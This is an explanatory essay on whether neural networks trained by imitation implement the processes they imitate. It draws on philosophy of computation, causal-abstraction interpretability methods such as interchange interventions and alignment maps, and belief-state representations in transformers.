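# How to tell whether a neural network trained by imitation implements the process it imitates

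## Imitation training and what a network may learn from it

Imitation training means training a neural network to predict or reproduce the recorded outputs of some process. The process might be a person writing, a chess player choosing moves or a planet travelling along its orbit. Language models are first trained this way, on very large collections of human text. A well-trained network produces outputs much like the recorded ones. It may do this by carrying out something like the original process internally, or by a different method. Philosophers and cognitive scientists argued over this difference for decades before language models existed, and researchers can now look for it inside the networks.

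### How the training works

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one on text, developers first split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, give the example of "metaphysics", which is split into "met", "aph" and "ysics" for GPT-4. Similar numbers can also be split differently. For GPT-3, "940" is one token and "941" is two.

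In next-token prediction, the network takes in text and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually followed. If the network gave that token probability p, its error is −log p, which is about 0.69 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. After each comparison, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The parameters start out random, and the average error falls over billions of steps. Because the error depends only on p, two networks that arrive at the same p by entirely different calculations have the same error.

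Behavioural cloning applies the same idea to actions. Each record pairs a situation with the action a demonstrator took in it, and the network learns to give that action a high probability. Next-token prediction also fits this pattern, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. Internet text has millions of authors, so a language model's data comes from many generating processes rather than one.

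Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention brings information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a second step then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into next-token probabilities. The numbers it computes along the way, called activations, change with the input, unlike its parameters, which stay fixed after training.

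A vector with a thousand entries marks a point in a space of a thousand dimensions, and directions in that space can represent meaning. Millière and Buckner recall an early demonstration with word vectors, in which subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a point close to "queen". The difference between "woman" and "man" is a direction, and moving along it changes one feature of a word while leaving most others unchanged.

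### Four things a network could learn

Suppose a person adds pairs of two-digit numbers and a network trains on the answers. There are 90 × 90 = 8,100 such problems, and the training data covers 6,000 of them. The person works in columns. For 47 + 38, 7 and 8 make 15, so the person writes 5 and carries 1, and then 4, 3 and 1 make 8. On 3% of the problems that need a carry, the person forgets it, which here would give 75. The network is trained to predict what the person writes, including mistakes, so the best possible prediction for 47 + 38 gives 85 a probability of 97% and 75 a probability of 3%.

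A network can match the records by acting as a lookup table. It stores each problem with its answers and retrieves them when the problem comes up again, so it has no answer for the 2,100 problems outside the records. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and has no entry for 13 × 12. Networks can memorise on this scale. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which networks learned labels for millions of items, even though experimenters had assigned the labels at random and there was no rule to find.

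The network might instead learn heuristics, many narrow rules that each work on some inputs but share no underlying procedure. One rule could link final digits 7 and 8 to a final digit 5. Another could link a number in the high forties and a number in the high thirties to an answer in the eighties. Together they give 85 without carrying. Enough such rules would cover all 8,100 problems. Real networks do use heuristics. *Representation in large language models* describes how the language model BERT relied partly on shared vocabulary when judging whether one sentence follows from another. By that rule, "The nurse called the plumber" implies "The plumber called the nurse". BERT did well on common test sets but failed on one where the rule gives wrong answers.

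Third, the network could learn a different procedure that predicts equally well. It could round 38 up to 40, get 87 and subtract 2, a method that works for every pair, recorded or not. To match the slips, it could shift 3% of the probability to an answer ten lower whenever the final digits add up to more than nine. Its predictions would then match the person's habits exactly, even though the 3% would come from a separate adjustment at the end, while the person's slips come from dropping a carry.

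The network could instead learn the generating process itself. It would have one internal state for the sum of the units, another for the carry and another for the tens, each feeding the next as in the person's working. The 3% would enter where the carry passes to the tens. Roughly, a network implements a process when its internal states and the causal links between them match the process's steps.

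Real networks may combine these, using a table for common problems and rules for the rest. The categories also lack sharp boundaries. Some critics describe language models as fuzzy tables that retrieve the nearest stored item. A fuzzy table for translation that had no entry for "kitty" could match its letter pairs to those in "kitten" and return *chaton*. *Representation in large language models* replies that the groupings such a system uses are already learned representations of its inputs. The addition example supports this, because a network that retrieves 84, the stored answer to 47 + 37, must still use the difference between the two problems to get 85 for 47 + 38.

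A language model's training objective does not settle whether it can reason. Millière and Buckner use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for the common argument that a language model cannot reason because it only predicts the next token. They compare it to arguing that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. That description of the piano is true, but it leaves open what the hammers and strings can do when properly arranged.

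### Block's lookup-table machine

The best-known argument that a system's outputs are not enough to establish how it produces them is a 1981 thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person. *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block's paper, attacks a refined version of the test that defines intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks.

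Block notes that a person can type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour. He imagines a huge team of programmers listing every string that reads as a conversation in which one party replies sensibly. A machine stores the list. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. The machine can reply sensibly to whatever the judge types for the whole hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand.

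Another of Block's examples is closer to imitation training. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. Jones relays each grandmaster's moves to the other board, so all of the brilliant play comes from the grandmasters.

Philosophers still dispute Block's conclusion about intelligence. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that his machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. The question of what a network has learned needs only the weaker premise that two systems can produce the same replies in different ways. Block's machine shows this whether or not one accepts his view of intelligence.

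Whether a system succeeds or fails at a task does not settle whether it uses a particular method. *Representation in large language models* describes a driver, Maha, whose partner calls with a request to pick up the children from school on the way home. Maha has never driven to the school from that starting point, but arrives home with the children. Maha may have used a map, tried every road in turn or followed a habit of turning right that happens to lead to the school. Coming home without the children would not show that Maha lacked a map either, since roadworks could have blocked every route.

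Block was the first to raise the objection that nobody could build his table. He guessed that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour of conversation contains a hundred of them, which gives 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that a definition of intelligence fails if a counterexample is even logically possible.

Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, accepts the logic but bases a test on the size of the table. Each further bit of conversation doubles the number of conversations a complete table must cover. Shieber takes an estimate of the information capacity of the universe, about 10^120 bits, and generously raises it to 10^200. Even that much storage runs out after about 670 bits of English, which is about 140 words, or less than a minute of talk. A judge needs only a sample of conversations,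 because by Shieber's bound, a system that can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations has about a 1 in 10^27 chance of passing more than three quarters of 1,000 randomly chosen ones. The table would be even larger if it had to hold every string of words and not just plausible English. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) counts 10^400 entries for 100-word conversations over a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

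A model like Llama 2 cannot be using a complete table in a long conversation, because it is too small to store one. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters, according to Millière and Buckner. At 16 bits each, that is about 10^12 bits of storage. By Shieber's arithmetic, a complete table of that size could cover only about eight words of conversation.

How much a limit on parameters rules out depends on the domain. Storing the 8,100 addition problems takes only a few kilobytes, so the limit rules out nothing there. In open conversation it rules out a complete table, but the network could still have learned a partial table, heuristics, a different procedure or the generating process. Block had already sketched a smaller machine that combined a modest store of conversations with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's psychiatrist program, which picked out keywords such as "father"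 and returned stock replies. Block noted that most people drift and misread in a long conversation, so a machine that only had to match them could get by with less.

### Fixing the level of description

The network that rounds 38 up to 40 and the person both add, but only the person carries. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe any device that processes information. The computational level covers what function the device computes, here addition, and why that function suits the task. The algorithmic level covers how the device represents its inputs and outputs and the steps that lead from one to the other. The third level covers the physical parts, such as neurons, transistors or gears. Column addition and rounding are thus two algorithms for the same function, and column addition can run on a brain or on a mechanical calculator.

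The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn drew a related distinction between two ways a model can match a mind. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) explain that he called two systems weakly equivalent when they compute the same input–output function, and strongly equivalent when they also use the same algorithm and the same functional architecture, meaning the same set of basic operations. Richardson and colleagues think strong equivalence is too strict a standard for comparing a transformer with a brain. They rename Pylyshyn's standard "hard" equivalence and use "strong" for a looser match on seven features of problem solving, such as trial and revision, so the meaning of "strong equivalence" depends on the author.

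Richardson and colleagues describe Centaur as at most weakly equivalent to human cognition. Centaur is a language model that researchers trained further on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices in new tasks better than models that psychologists designed for those tasks. Yet it often still fits human choices after experimenters remove the task instructions or make them misleading, which suggests that it makes little use of what the instructions mean. Even weak equivalence may be too generous a description, because Centaur's outputs differ from people's when the inputs change.

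Evidence for strong equivalence has to concern what happens between input and output. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, Pylyshyn asks why a calculator might be especially fast at the logarithm of 1. Someone may have stored the answer in advance. Similarly, a person who takes longer to add 47 + 38 than 41 + 38 is probably carrying. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that timings and verbal reports cannot decide between rival models of the mind unless the states in a model correspond to kinds of brain state, and that researchers therefore have to study mental procedures and the brain together. Timing is even less useful with a transformer, which runs through the same layers for easy and hard sums. However, researchers with access to a network can read and alter every activation in it, which nobody can do with a brain.

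Research on copying brains into software uses a similar pair of terms, simulation and emulation. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) define a simulation as matching a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing the internal causes behind them. An emulation matches the outputs because it also reproduces those causes, "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely invent an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. They argue that the diary contains far too little information to specify the writer's brain.

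The "chosen level" matters. Block also imagined a computer that predicts a person's replies by calculating the path of every particle in the person's body. This computer faithfully emulates the person at the level of particles, but Block held that it only computes trajectories, even when the person is doing philosophy. One can doubt that verdict, but the example shows that a match at one level does not by itself establish a match at another.

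Even for a single method, whether the network implements the person's addition can depend on the level of description. The person who carries the 1 in 47 + 38 probably doesn't work out 7 + 8 but remembers that it makes 15. At a fine enough grain, then, part of the person's process is itself a lookup table, and a network that stores one-digit sums would match that part. At the computational level, the network implements the person's addition under any of the four outcomes, provided its answers are correct. If the description is "add the units, carry, add the tens", only the fourth outcome qualifies, and at the level of neurons none do.

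### Training beyond imitation

Today's leading models are also trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network towards outputs that earn a high score, whether or not anyone wrote them. Millière and Buckner describe one common form, in which people rank several of a model's responses, a second model learns to predict those rankings, and the first model is trained further on the second's scores. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, developers can reward correct answers directly.

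In the addition case, rewarding correct sums would train the network to stop answering 75. The network might keep the person's column method without the error, or it might switch to rounding if that scored better. Similarly, finding planning inside a current model does not by itself show whether the planning came from predicting human text or from the later rewards. Comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning would help, where developers make both versions available. Small research models trained only by imitation give clearer evidence about imitation, but they are much less like the systems people use.

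## What it means for a network to implement a process

To test whether a real network implements a process, researchers need an exact rule for when one of the network's internal states matches a step of the process. The obvious rule is far too permissive. Philosophers noticed in the 1980s that under this rule a rock counts as running every program, and in 2025 researchers proved that a similar problem arises for neural networks.

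### Rocks and walls that run programs

The simplest test for whether a system implements a computation pairs the system's physical states with the computation's states. The system passes if, whenever the computation moves from one state to another, the system moves between the corresponding physical states. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that any rock passes this test for any computation without inputs.

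*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the argument with a machine that alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation and gravity from outside keep disturbing the rock, so its complete physical state never repeats, and its states in the seven successive minutes, s1 to s7, all differ. If *a* means "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and *b* means "s2, s4 or s6", the rock goes through *a, b, a, b, a, b, a*, just as the machine goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. The same method works for a machine with any number of states. In 1990 the philosopher John Searle argued similarly that, under the right interpretation, a wall runs the word processor WordStar. Putnam used his argument against the theory that having a mind is a matter of running the right computation, since that theory would then imply that rocks have minds.

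Chalmers replies that implementation depends on what a system would do in other circumstances as well as what it does. If the machine moves from A to B, the rock has to move to *b* whenever it is in *a*, however it got there. Had someone kicked the rock at 12:03, it might have ended up in a state that is neither *a* nor *b*. The machine may also have rules for states C and D that never came up in those seven minutes, and the rock needs matching states for these too. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, responds with the weaker claim that over a finite stretch of time, every open system implements the trace of such a machine, meaning the states the machine passes through on one run. A trace is of little use for predicting what a network will do with other inputs.

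Chalmers shows that even the stronger rule is too permissive. A system with a clock that reliably ticks through its states and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it satisfies the rule for every machine without inputs. If a system takes inputs, adding a dial and a complete record of those inputs makes it satisfy the rule for every machine that has the same outputs. Suppose one machine always outputs 0, while another checks whether its input is prime and then outputs 0 either way. With a dial and an input record added, the first machine implements the second by this rule, although it never tests whether a number is prime.

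Chalmers therefore requires the parts to match as well. He treats a state of the computation as a list of components, such as the units digit, the carry and the tens digit in column addition. Each component must have its own physical region, and the regions must affect one another according to the computation's rules. Without separate regions, a component could be any function of the whole system's state, and the earlier trick would work again. Chalmers admits that some fakes still pass, such as a system that copies its entire contents into every one of its parts at each step. But with three parts, such a system would grow about 5 × 10^47 times larger in a hundred steps, so none will occur in practice.

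### Causal models and interventions

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) formalizes the demand for matching causes by describing both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with its possible values and a rule that computes it from other variables. Running the model means applying the rules in order, starting from the inputs. An intervention overrides one or more rules, for instance by holding a variable at 1 regardless of the inputs, and leaves the other rules unchanged.

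Let L be the low-level model, here the network, and let H be the high-level model, the algorithm. Two translations connect them. The function τ (tau) turns a state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and ω (omega) turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The models match if, for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here L_i is the network after intervention *i*, and Run gives the values of all the variables once the model has run. Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention, applying it to the algorithm and running that. Making no change counts as an intervention, so the ordinary outputs must also agree.

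The equation leaves open which translations to allow. In the strictest case, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons, whose activations fix the variable's value. This resembles Chalmers's separate regions. Trained networks rarely fit this case, because they tend to spread several variables over the same neurons. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow using a reversible function to re-describe the activations in new coordinates before grouping them. A new coordinate might be a weighted sum of many neurons' activations. The function and the grouping together form an alignment map, which matches parts of the activations to variables.

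Under their definition, a network implements an algorithm if some alignment map from a permitted class makes the equation hold. They call this relation abstraction-under-translation. The definition does not specify the permitted class, and most of the dispute is about how to choose it.

### A network that implements a circuit

Their main example is a task that psychologists give to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and should answer "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both pairs, and "no" otherwise. For example, the answer is "yes" for two diamonds beside two smiling faces, and for a diamond and a square beside a smiling face and a frowning one. It is "no" for two diamonds beside a smiling face and a frowning one. People and chimpanzees can learn this task, but pigeons have not shown that they can.

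An equality gate outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ. Three such gates solve the task. The four objects, A1 to A4, are each 0 or 1. One gate compares A1 with A2 to give B1, another compares A3 with A4 to give B2, and the last compares B1 with B2 to give the answer C, where 1 means "yes".

Geiger and colleagues also describe a small network that implements this circuit. It uses the function ReLU(n), which equals n if n is positive and 0 otherwise. From the inputs x1 to x4, the first layer computes

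h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3).

The second layer computes

k1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4), k2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2), k3 = ReLU(h1 + h2), k4 = ReLU(h3 + h4).

The output is y = ReLU(k1 + k2 − 0.99k3 − 0.99k4), where y = 0 means "yes" and any positive number means "no". One input of each kind gives these values:

| Input | Pairs | First layer | Second layer | y | Answer |
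|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | same, same | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1, 0, 1, 1 | different, same | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | same, different | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | different, different | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | yes |

In the last row, k3 and k4 are both 1, so the negative weights make the sum inside the final ReLU −1.98 and the output 0. If the weights were +0.99, the output would be 1.98 and the network's answer would be "no", which is wrong.

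The alignment map here only needs to group neurons. The pair h1 and h2 stands for B1, which is 1 when they are equal and 0 otherwise. The pair h3 and h4 stands for B2 in the same way.

An interchange intervention tests this. It runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces some of its activations with those from another input, the source. If the base is 0, 0, 1, 1 and the source is 1, 0, 0, 1, swapping in the source's value of B1 changes B1 in the circuit from 1 to 0 and leaves B2 at 1, so the answer should change to "no". In the network, the swap changes h1 and h2 from 0, 0 to the source's 1, 0 and leaves h3 and h4 at 0, 0. The second layer then becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, and y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which means "no". Both inputs give "yes" on their own, so the network cannot have copied this "no" from either.

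Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. For B1 in this network, it is 100%. All 16 × 16 = 256 combinations of base and source give the predicted output because the second layer uses only the sum h1 + h2, which is 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a differing one.

The same test applies to the adding network of the previous section. With 41 + 38 as the base and 47 + 38 as the source, we replace the base's carry with the source's. If the network adds in columns, it should now answer 89, although the correct sums are 79 and 85. Success would show that the network uses the column method. Determining whether the person who produced the training data also used it would require evidence about that person.

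Real networks seldom reach 100%, and a score such as 95% is open to interpretation. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that gives a wrong answer because it treats one differing pair as if it matched. An algorithm that included this mistake would fit the network perfectly. The three-gate circuit fits slightly worse but is a better explanation, because it is simpler and allows one to say that the network has misrepresented the pair.

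Geiger and colleagues report that a network trained on this task did not match the circuit neuron by neuron, but did match it after they rotated its activations (a linear change of coordinates). This is good evidence that we have to allow some re-description of the network, but it does not establish how much.

### When the alignment map does the work

A second circuit, which Geiger and colleagues call M*, shows what a more permissive map can do. It has two internal variables. D1 represents whether the first pair matches, like B1. D2 is the answer to the whole problem, computed from all four inputs in one step, and the output C copies D2. Nothing depends on D1, and no variable represents whether the second pair matches.

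M* fails the test if we simply swap D1 between runs. The swap never changes M*'s output, so the output matches the three-gate circuit's only when the base and the source have the same value of B1, which happens in half of the 256 combinations.

A different alignment map re-describes D1 and D2 as B1 and B2, where B1 is D1 and B2 is the output of an equality gate applied to D1 and D2. The map is reversible because applying an equality gate to B1 and B2 gives D2 back. We can repeat the earlier intervention with this map. On the base, D1 and D2 are both 1, so B1 = 1 and B2 = 1. The source has B1 = 0. After the swap, B1 is 0 and B2 is 1, which the reverse map turns into D1 = 0 and D2 = 0. M* copies D2 and outputs "no", as the three-gate circuit predicts. M* also matches the circuit's predictions for the other 255 combinations.

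M* therefore implements the three-gate circuit if the permitted class includes this map, even though M* never compares B1 with B2 when it runs normally. The reverse map makes that comparison during the intervention and writes the result where M* will copy it.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this problem is general. If an alignment map can be any reversible function of each layer's activations, then every network implements every algorithm that solves the same task. The theorem covers interventions that give variables values they would take on some input, possibly after other interventions of this kind. It rests on five assumptions:

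- One could list the possible inputs one after another, as one can with all finite texts.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, for each possible output, some setting of the activations makes the network produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables a place in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
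- Without interventions, the network gives the correct output for every input, as the algorithm does.

The proof builds the map layer by layer. Since no layer loses information, the activations identify the input. There are more real numbers than inputs, even if the list of inputs is endless, so the map can give each input its own number in every coordinate. Each coordinate alone then identifies the input. An interchange intervention mixes coordinates from different inputs, creating combinations that no single input produces. The reverse map sends each of these combinations to an unused setting of the activations for which the network gives the same output as the algorithm.

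The resulting map is a lookup table of the algorithm's outcomes under every possible intervention. Whoever builds it works out those outcomes in advance, as the programmers of Block's conversation machine work out its replies. The theorem also resembles Chalmers's result that a system with a record of its inputs implements every computation with the right outputs. Activations that identify the input are such a record. Chalmers ruled out these implementations by requiring each component to have its own region, but an unlimited alignment map removes that requirement.

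The assumption about outputs usually holds, at least approximately, in imitation training, because training makes the network's outputs match those of the process. So if the maps are unrestricted, a network that adds by rounding also implements column addition, and the definition cannot distinguish networks that implement the process from networks that only imitate its outputs.

### Perfect scores from untrained networks

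The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues looked for maps using distributed alignment search. This method keeps the network's parameters fixed, performs many interchange interventions and adjusts the map until the network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions. They compared three kinds of map: simple groupings of neurons, linear maps, and non-linear maps that were themselves small reversible neural networks.

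A three-layer network trained on the same-or-different task reached more than 99% accuracy. With linear maps, its match to the three-gate circuit was much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network stores its comparisons. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so that difference disappeared. The non-linear maps also reached over 80% interchange-intervention accuracy on networks with random parameters, which had learned nothing.

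Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of language models with published copies from many stages of training. In the test sentences, one of two named people gives something to the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm stores whether the giver was named first or second in its one internal variable, then outputs the other name. The models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but those with 31 and 70 million did not. Yet with non-linear maps, untrained models of all four sizes reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy.

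The theorem does not explain this result, because it assumes that the network solves the task without interventions, and an untrained model does not. The definition rules out untrained models because their ordinary outputs differ from the algorithm's.

Untrained models can still score 100% because the measure counts only runs with an intervention. In those runs, the map rewrites the activations partway through, and the later layers turn them into an output. If the map has learned which activations lead to which name, it can make even random layers output the correct answer. The experiments therefore show a weakness in the accuracy measure, separate from the weakness in the definition that the theorem shows. Reporting the network's ordinary accuracy beside the intervention score, as Sutter and colleagues do, identifies the untrained models but would not identify a network that solves the task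 by a different method.

A further experiment distinguishes the trained model from the untrained one more clearly. In the main tests, Sutter and colleagues checked each map on new sentences that reused the same names. When they used entirely different names in the check, they could no longer find a working map for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear one fairly high. The untrained model's map had apparently learned facts about particular names.

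### Which maps to allow

Many researchers permit only linear maps. A linear map can rotate or stretch the space of activations, but it cannot compute whether two variables are equal, so this restriction excludes the map that rescued M*. Information that a linear function can extract is also more likely to be in a form the network itself uses, because later layers can easily use it.

Sutter and colleagues tested linear and non-linear maps on networks whose method they knew. The task was to decide whether "P and Q, or Q and R" is true, where P, Q and R each say that two inputs are equal. One algorithm works out "P and Q" and "Q and R" separately. Another uses the equivalent form "Q, and either P or R". They trained some networks to store the first algorithm's intermediate results in chosen neurons, and others to store the second's. In the layer containing those neurons, linear maps fitted the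 algorithm the network was trained to use almost perfectly. They fitted the other algorithm with about 75% accuracy in the first group of networks and about 65% in the second. Non-linear maps fitted both algorithms almost perfectly in both groups.

This is strong evidence that linear maps can tell algorithms apart and that powerful maps can fail to. But the experiment favoured linear maps, because the researchers had put the variables in particular neurons. A network trained only to produce outputs may store them differently. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols non-linearly, using a vector's direction for the symbol and its size for the position. They know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues think non-linear storage is more common and cite the days of the week, which some language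 models arrange in a circle. Geiger and colleagues class such features as linear but multi-dimensional, so part of the disagreement is over what "linear" means. Linear maps can also compute part of the answer themselves. In the experiments with names, they sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task.

Another option is to allow complex maps but penalize their complexity. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a non-linear map with eight layers scored nearly 100% throughout training, even before the model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. Maps with one or two layers reached 100% only later, and linear maps came close only at the end. The complexity needed for a high score therefore fell during training, which shows that training changed something. This change would not be visible from the eight-layer score alone. But nobody has a principled way to decide how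 much complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. Researchers who use probes, the simple functions that read variables from activations, have not settled the same question.

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) accept that a system can implement a computation under an observer's clever coding, but they reserve the term "intrinsic realization" for cases in which the states are the system's own. Each state must be a distinction that affects how the system behaves. M* seems to fail this requirement, since nothing in it depends on D1. The requirement fits most people's intuitions, but it is hard to apply to a large network, where almost every difference in activations has some effect. Chalmers declined to attack Putnam's odd groupings as "unnatural" for a similar reason. He doubted that an objective line between natural and unnatural states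 could rule them out.

Geiger and colleagues instead accept the weak definition. They argue that even a contrived map correctly describes how to control the network by intervening on it, so M* does implement the three-gate circuit, but that such a map lacks explanatory value. People ask which algorithm a network uses mainly because they want to predict what it will do in cases they have not seen. If a child solves the pairs task with shapes and faces by using the three-gate method, the child should also manage shapes and arrows, provided the child can tell "up" from "down". A model that checks whether a price lies between two numbers should still work when the currency changes from dollars to lira. They cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models would behave on tasks altered in this way.

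This approach lets researchers test what would otherwise be a dispute about definitions, and the experiment with new names supports it. Under this approach, a claim of implementation applies to a certain range of inputs. The small ReLU network matches the three-gate circuit perfectly when the inputs are 0 or 1. Given the inputs 200, 0, 1 and 0, it computes y = 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01 and outputs "no", although both pairs differ. It makes this error whenever both pairs differ but one difference is more than 199 times the other.

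Prediction on new inputs is not sufficient by itself, because a powerful map can learn an algorithm well enough to apply it to new cases whether or not the network uses it. The map for M* works on every possible input because an equality gate is a general rule, and the non-linear maps that fitted the wrong algorithm did so on examples they had not seen. The most convincing evidence combines a simple map with new inputs. For the adding network, a researcher could fit a linear map for the carry on some of the 6,000 training problems and then swap carries among the 2,100 problems that the network never saw.

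## What accurate prediction requires a network to compute

We can draw some conclusions about a network from how well it predicts, without examining its activations. A perfect predictor has to distinguish any two pasts that lead to different futures. It does not have to copy the process that produced the data, which for many processes is quite a different task.

### Predicting someone else's coin

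A person has two coins. The first lands heads 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. After each toss, the person has a 10% chance of switching coins. An observer sees only the results and tries to predict the next one, initially assuming that both coins are equally likely to be in use.

Suppose the first toss is heads. The first coin gives heads nine times as often as the second, so the probability that the person tossed the first coin rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The person may then have switched coins, so the probability that the first coin comes next is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The probability of another head is 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756. More generally, if *b* is the probability of the first coin before a toss, a head changes it to 0.1 + 0.72*b*/(0.1 + 0.8*b*) for the next toss. After a tail, the same formula applies to the probability of the second coin.

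A belief state is a probability distribution over the hidden states of a process, given what the observer has seen. Here a single number, the probability of the first coin, specifies it.

| Tosses so far | Belief in the first coin | Chance of heads next |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| heads | 0.82 | 0.756 |
| heads, heads | 0.881 | 0.805 |
| tails, heads | 0.631 | 0.605 |
| heads, tails | 0.369 | 0.395 |

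The person always holds one coin, but the observer is never certain which, because the person might just have switched. Even in an endless run of heads, the observer's belief levels off at about 0.889. An ideal predictor is therefore never in the same state as the process it predicts, but it can still imitate the person perfectly. If it outputs heads with probability 0.756, updates its belief on its own output, and keeps sampling and updating this way, its sequences will have exactly the same statistics as the person's.

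The predictor also needs more memory than the person tossing the coins. The person needs only two states, one for each coin, but exact prediction requires infinitely many because every different sequence of tosses leaves the predictor with a different belief. The belief is always above 0.52 after a head and below 0.48 after a tail, so its value reveals the last result. Undoing the last update then gives the previous belief, which reveals the result before that, and so on back to the start.

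Nearly exact prediction requires far less than exact prediction. An observer who remembers only the last toss has an average error of 0.556, measured as in training by −log *p*. Remembering two tosses reduces this to 0.537, and three to 0.532. No observer, however good their memory, can get below about 0.531. A lookup table with eight entries, one for each sequence of three tosses, is therefore almost as good as the ideal predictor, and we could not tell from a low error which of the two a network had learned.

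### Causal states

James Crutchfield, Cosma Shalizi and others developed computational mechanics, which gives a general account of what a predictor has to remember. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. An ideal predictor has to keep track of which causal state a history belongs to, but it can discard every other detail of the history.

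To predict a whole sequence accurately, a network may have to distinguish histories that give the same next-token prediction. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a process that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. An observer who joins partway through and sees 0, 1 knows that a random bit comes next and that a 0 follows it. An observer who sees 1, 0 doesn't know where in the pattern the process is. The next bit is again equally likely to be 0 or 1, but if it is 0, the one after it must be 1. The two histories belong to different causal states because they give different predictions for later bits. A predictor that merged them would give the right probabilities for the next bit but the wrong ones for the bit after it.

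Training a network only to predict the next token can still favor keeping information about later ones. Shai and colleagues cite a proof by Shalizi and Crutchfield that implies this for recurrent networks, which carry a single memory forward from token to token. If such a network predicts as well as possible, its memory must contain all the information from past tokens that helps predict future ones. The implication is less clear for transformers, which can access earlier tokens directly.

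Causal states depend only on the statistics of the data, and infinitely many processes with hidden states can generate the same data, so causal states cannot identify the process behind it. If the person alternated between two identical 90% coins, nobody could tell from the tosses, and a perfect predictor would not need to represent the alternation.

### Belief states inside transformers

The theory covers ideal predictors, so Shai and colleagues tested whether trained networks, which are imperfect, also track belief states. They trained small transformers on artificial processes for which they could calculate the correct beliefs. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states and outputs the letters A, B and C. A belief about these states consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so each belief corresponds to a point in a triangle. The beliefs that an ideal observer of Mess3 can reach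 form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

The researchers fitted a linear map from the 64 activations at the end of the network to the correct beliefs, and the mapped activations reproduced the fractal. The map also worked on the 80% of examples left out of the fit. A map fitted to beliefs that had been shuffled among the inputs sent every point to the centre of the triangle.

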